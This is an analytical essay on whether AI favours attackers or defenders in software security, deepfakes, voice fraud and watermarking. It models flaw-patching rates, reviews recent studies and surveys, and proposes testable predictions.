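The fraction is the chance that defenders have missed any given flaw. If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, attackers have nine that defenders missed. If each side finds 50, attackers have 25. If each finds 90, attackers again have nine, and if each finds all 100, they have none. More effort on both sides therefore helps attackers at first and defenders later.

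The model treats a flaw as harmless once defenders find it, which is too generous. Suppose defenders get only a share *f* of the flaws they find fixed in time. If each side finds *x* flaws, the number attackers can use is then

x × (1 − f × x / N)

| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | All fixed in time | 80% fixed in time | One in eight fixed in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 30 | 47 |
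| 90 | 9 | 25 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 20 | 88 |

In the last column, the advantage never shifts to defenders, because that happens only if they get more than half of the flaws they find fixed in time. The one-in-eight figure covers one company's reports at one point in time, and maintainers will fix more of those flaws later. But the calculation shows that the optimistic half of the theory depends on repair, just as the outcome of the race between attackers and defenders depends on how quickly fixes reach users.

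Garfinkel and Dafoe also assume that nobody adds new flaws and that the two sides search independently. New code does add flaws, which weakens the case for defenders, but the case is stronger if the searches overlap, because defenders can remove the flaws that both sides find. GLM-5.3 rediscovered the same unpublished Firefox flaw in every attempt, which suggests that the overlap can be large.

The same pattern appears in other kinds of conflict if defenders can eventually cover every point of attack and full coverage of a point stops attacks there. Missile defence probably doesn't meet these conditions, because interceptors miss and a ship can launch only a limited number of them. If each interceptor has an 80% chance of stopping its missile, on average 20 out of 100 missiles get through, and 200 out of 1,000, so the attacker keeps gaining even when both sides grow equally.

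Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that fool people, such as phishing, to later research. Detecting fakes seems closer to missile defence than to fixing software flaws. A detector that catches 80% of fakes lets through 200 of every 1,000 fakes, however many items it checks. A second detector helps, but if both detectors tend to miss the same fakes, it helps less than a second interceptor would. Defenders also have no fixed list of possible fakes to work through.

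### What happened at the Glasswing companies

*Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) tests what happens in practice when defenders search harder for flaws. It compares 13 American organisations that had early access to Claude Mythos Preview with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms exclude. Relative to the Chinese firms, the 13 more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed. The 13 were no slower to fix flaws that outside researchers reported through the Zero Day Initiative.

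Attackers had previously exploited 1.4% of the 13 organisations' flaws within a month of disclosure. That share fell by about two-thirds relative to the Chinese firms. Most of the fall was in flaws that attackers were already exploiting at disclosure, which Mosk takes as a sign that defenders were finding flaws before attackers did.

That is possible, but the number of exploited flaws didn't change. If a company discloses 100 flaws and attackers exploit two, then later discloses 250 and attackers again exploit two, the share falls from 2% to 0.8% even though attackers are no worse off. The study is reassuring in that many more disclosures didn't lead to more attacks, but it is much weaker evidence that attackers were running short of flaws.

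Flaws in the 13 organisations' code don't seem close to running out either. Total reports from outside researchers roughly tripled, mostly because of newcomers, whereas they should have fallen if defenders had already found nearly everything. The total rose even though outside researchers who had previously worked only on these organisations' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and moved to other companies' software.

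Mosk acknowledges that he can't see whether users installed the fixes. The comparison is also lopsided, since the average Chinese firm had disclosed less than one flaw a month, while the average Glasswing organisation had disclosed 29. Because Anthropic kept the model closed, attackers didn't get the same boost as defenders, which open weights would have given them.

### What security experts expected

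Potter, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape*, asked specialists whom AI would benefit more, on a scale from 0 (only attackers) to 100 (only defenders). The average answer was 34 for the next two years, 44 for five years and 50 for ten.

The survey spread from colleague to colleague. Of the 129 people who opened it, only 34 finished, and at most 46 answered any one question. With that many answers, the standard error is around four points, so these respondents did lean towards attackers in the short run. Individual answers varied widely, so the ten-year average doesn't mean that they expected a tie. Even for the next two years, about 29% expected defenders to benefit more. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites the survey as a sign of "growing consensus" that AI may favour attackers, but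 such a small sample is weak evidence of consensus.

The reasons are more useful than the scores. Attackers can adopt unreliable tools sooner because they lose little when an attempt fails, while one missed intrusion or bad patch can seriously harm a defender. Defenders also have to test and install their fixes, and respondents expected AI to help less with that than with any other stage of defence. Potter and colleagues reviewed 183 papers and found none specifically on using AI to deploy fixes. The backlog of unfixed flaws in 2026 is what we would expect from this argument.

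They also list defensive abilities that attackers can reuse. For example, software that finds flaws can also find targets, and software that writes patches can help write exploits. These examples show that both sides benefit, but not which benefits more.

Their reasons for long-term optimism offer little support for open release. One is that defenders may get new techniques before attackers do, an advantage that open release removes. Others, such as greater resources and more secure ways of writing software, don't depend on whether models are open.

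Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, take a broader approach and sort the influences into six groups:

- what the system can do
- who can use it
- how easily people can adapt it
- how it spreads
- what safeguards it has
- the political and legal setting

When the scheme is applied to disinformation, several of its factors help both sides. For instance, a model that is easy to modify helps propagandists remove its filters and defenders update their detectors.

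The scheme is a sensible checklist for comparing models, though Corsi and colleagues say it still needs measurable indicators. It is less useful for comparing areas of harm. Five of the six groups describe the AI system, so it is hard to use them to explain why the same open release helps defenders in one area and not in another. Corsi and colleagues recognise that a system can favour attack in one area and defence in another, but we need to know more about the defence itself to predict which it will favour.

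### Eight questions about a defence

The table applies eight questions to one typical defence from each area. The watermark column assumes an open generator.

| | Deepfake detector | Voice-clone detector | Watermark | Software patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does one fix protect? | Users of the updated detector | Customers of the bank or phone company running it | Anyone who checks, but only against marked content | Everyone who installs it |
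| How fast can it spread, and who controls that? | Days to months; each platform decides | Days to months; each company decides | The developer adds it before release; users control it afterwards | Days for browsers, months for many devices; often the maker |
| Is success cheap to check? | No; false alarms dominate when fakes are rare | No, for the same reason | Yes if the mark is present; its absence proves little | Usually; rerun the attack and the normal tests |
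| Does the harm depend on deceiving someone? | Often, but not for sexual deepfakes | Yes | Often, but not for sexual deepfakes | Usually not |
| Must whoever runs the generator cooperate? | No | No | Yes | No |
| Can attackers test against it? | Yes, if it is public | Yes, if it is public; otherwise only by calling | Yes, if the reader is public | Yes, but the flaw stays closed on updated machines |
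| Is the stock of weaknesses finite? | No | No | No | Yes for a fixed program; new code adds more |
| Who pays? | Platforms and newsrooms | Banks and phone companies | The developer | The maker, who may be a volunteer |

The clearest difference between software and the other three areas is that software has a finite number of weaknesses. People are still finding many flaws, so the benefit so far probably comes from fixed flaws staying fixed, rather than from flaws running out. Easy checking also favours software, but it can't be enough by itself. A watermark detector can have a very low, calculable false alarm rate and still be useless against someone who leaves the watermark out.

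Watermarks have a poor record on open models because they depend on the abuser's cooperation. De Gregorio (2025) argues in *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* that once weights are public, users can bypass watermarking, monitoring and access controls. A defence that depends on the abuser's cooperation is unlikely to keep pace, however good its other features are. But detectors don't need that cooperation and still lag, so working without it doesn't guarantee that a defence will keep pace.

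Whether a harm depends on deception doesn't predict whether defence keeps pace, as a comparison of voice fraud, which does depend on it, with most software attacks, which don't, shows. The question is still worth asking first because it can rule out a kind of defence. Detectors, for example, can't help many victims of sexual deepfakes, who are harmed even when viewers know the images are fake.

What attackers gain from testing against a defence is a more useful predictor than whether they can test against it, because in every area they often can. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that when Grover's developers used their detector to filter out the articles it caught, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detector recovered only after training on many of the articles that had got through. By contrast, an attacker who studies a software patch learns how to attack machines that don't have it,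 but can't reopen the flaw on machines that do.

The other answers vary as much within areas as between them. Firefox updates itself every week, while fixes may take months to reach a home router. Budgets differ too. BitMind can pay for a constant supply of new fakes, which most academic teams can't. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that the customers of large technology companies get some protection from those companies' spending, but often run enough software of their own to need further investment. So the average for an area may not reflect any one defender's position.

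*Small models, big threats* (2026) describes defensive AI as promising against both digital fakes and cyberattacks. These answers give some reason to consider the two threats separately, at least when the defence against fakes is a detector.

### A patch and a voice-clone detector

Suppose a shopping website has an IDOR flaw that lets customers read one another's orders. A programmer adds the missing check, confirms that the attack no longer works, and runs the usual tests to make sure customers can still see their own orders. If the company runs the site itself, everyone is protected as soon as the new code goes live. If other shops run copies of the software, each has to install the fix, and attackers can read it in the meantime. But fewer shops are exposed as more of them update, and repeating the attack doesn't make it work on shops that have updated.

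Suppose a bank learns that criminals are using a new voice generator. It collects examples, retrains its detector and chooses a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of honest callers. The detector then catches 88% of cloned voices, as one did in Microsoft's call-centre test. If 10 of the day's 100,000 calls use cloned voices, the bank gets about nine true alarms and 1,000 false ones. Staff have to deal with every alarm, and about one cloned call still gets through. If criminals make ten times as many calls, about 12 get through.

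The patch protects more people over time as more of them install it, while the detector tends to protect fewer because criminals move on to generators it hasn't seen. The detector also doesn't help a grandfather who gets a call at home. Shevlane and Dafoe foresaw much of this in 2020, when they warned that screening calls for fake voices could require surveillance and a lot of computing, and could lead to false accusations against ordinary callers.

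They may have been too pessimistic about changing social habits, though, at least inside institutions. When a bank stops accepting voices as passwords, the change works much like a patch, because the bank controls it, it covers all customers, and no later voice generator can undo it. Holding suspicious payments for a few days works similarly. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) lists slowing things down, for example by limiting transfers or requiring a person's approval, among defenders' advantages over attackers. Families can agree to call back on a known number, but each family has to adopt that habit itself.

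Some software defences, such as programs that look for signs of an intrusion, raise false alarms and need constant updating, just as the voice-clone detector does. So the important difference seems to be between defences that remove a weakness and defences that have to recognise each attack. Both kinds exist in software and in voice fraud, but software has more weaknesses that someone can remove.

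That difference predicts whether a defence will last, but not whether open release will speed it up. Banks could drop voice logins without using any model, while builders of voice-clone detectors benefit from open synthesisers. In voice fraud, open weights have therefore helped most with detection, the less durable defence.

### How far to trust the list

Four areas are very few for testing eight features, especially when some of the features came from looking at the results. If defence had kept pace in only one area, and a coin toss decided whether each area had a given feature, that feature would still separate that area from the other three one time in eight. With eight features, the chance that at least one would do this is about 66%. The case for the features that seem to matter therefore rests mainly on their mechanisms, which we can examine one by one, and much less on how well they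 fit the table.

The table also depends on judgement. Counting "software" as a success gives more weight to Mozilla's hundreds of repairs than to the thousands of flaws that volunteers haven't fixed. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) warns that people use "offense-defense balance" to mean many things, including the cost of attacks, the damage they do and how often they happen. Defence can gain on one measure while losing on another.

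Whether defence keeps pace also changes over time. Attackers took weeks to exploit a published fix in 2020 and could take hours by 2026, which made slow updating far more dangerous. AI could also make patches easier to test and install, which would remove one of the main obstacles to repair. Bengio and colleagues say the balance between attack and defence can shift unpredictably, and they treat how to steer it towards safety as an open question.

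### Predictions that could fail

Forged identity documents, which none of the four areas covers, can test whether removing a weakness matters more than recognising attacks. If it does, checks that judge whether a photograph of a passport looks genuine should get worse with each generation of image models, while checks that read the passport's digitally signed chip should hold up much better. If the photograph checks still work as well after two or three new generations, without more false alarms or constant retraining, an important part of the list is wrong.

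Voice fraud offers a similar test. After the next big improvement in open voice models, banks that rely mainly on detectors should see losses from impersonation rise faster than banks that hold suspicious payments and don't accept voices as proof of identity. The comparison would have to allow for differences between the banks' customers, but banks already record most of the necessary data.

Open models that are better at building exploits should cause more trouble for routers and industrial equipment than for browsers that update themselves. If attacks on up-to-date browsers rise just as fast as attacks on those devices, quick deployment of fixes protects people less than the list implies.

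The idea that the stock of flaws is finite can also be tested. Researchers could take an old program that hardly changes, fix everything each new model finds, and then scan it with the next one. The number of new serious flaws found should fall after a few rounds. If it stays level through several generations of models, the stock may be finite but too large for that to matter, and defenders shouldn't count on catching up by searching.

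The prediction for watermarks is that California's rule for hosting sites will increase the share of ordinary AI pictures that carry a mark, but have little effect on the share of fraudulent ones that do. If investigators find by the end of 2028 that most fraudulent pictures from open generators still carry a readable mark, abusers are more careless than assumed in the list, and a defence that needs their cooperation can work.
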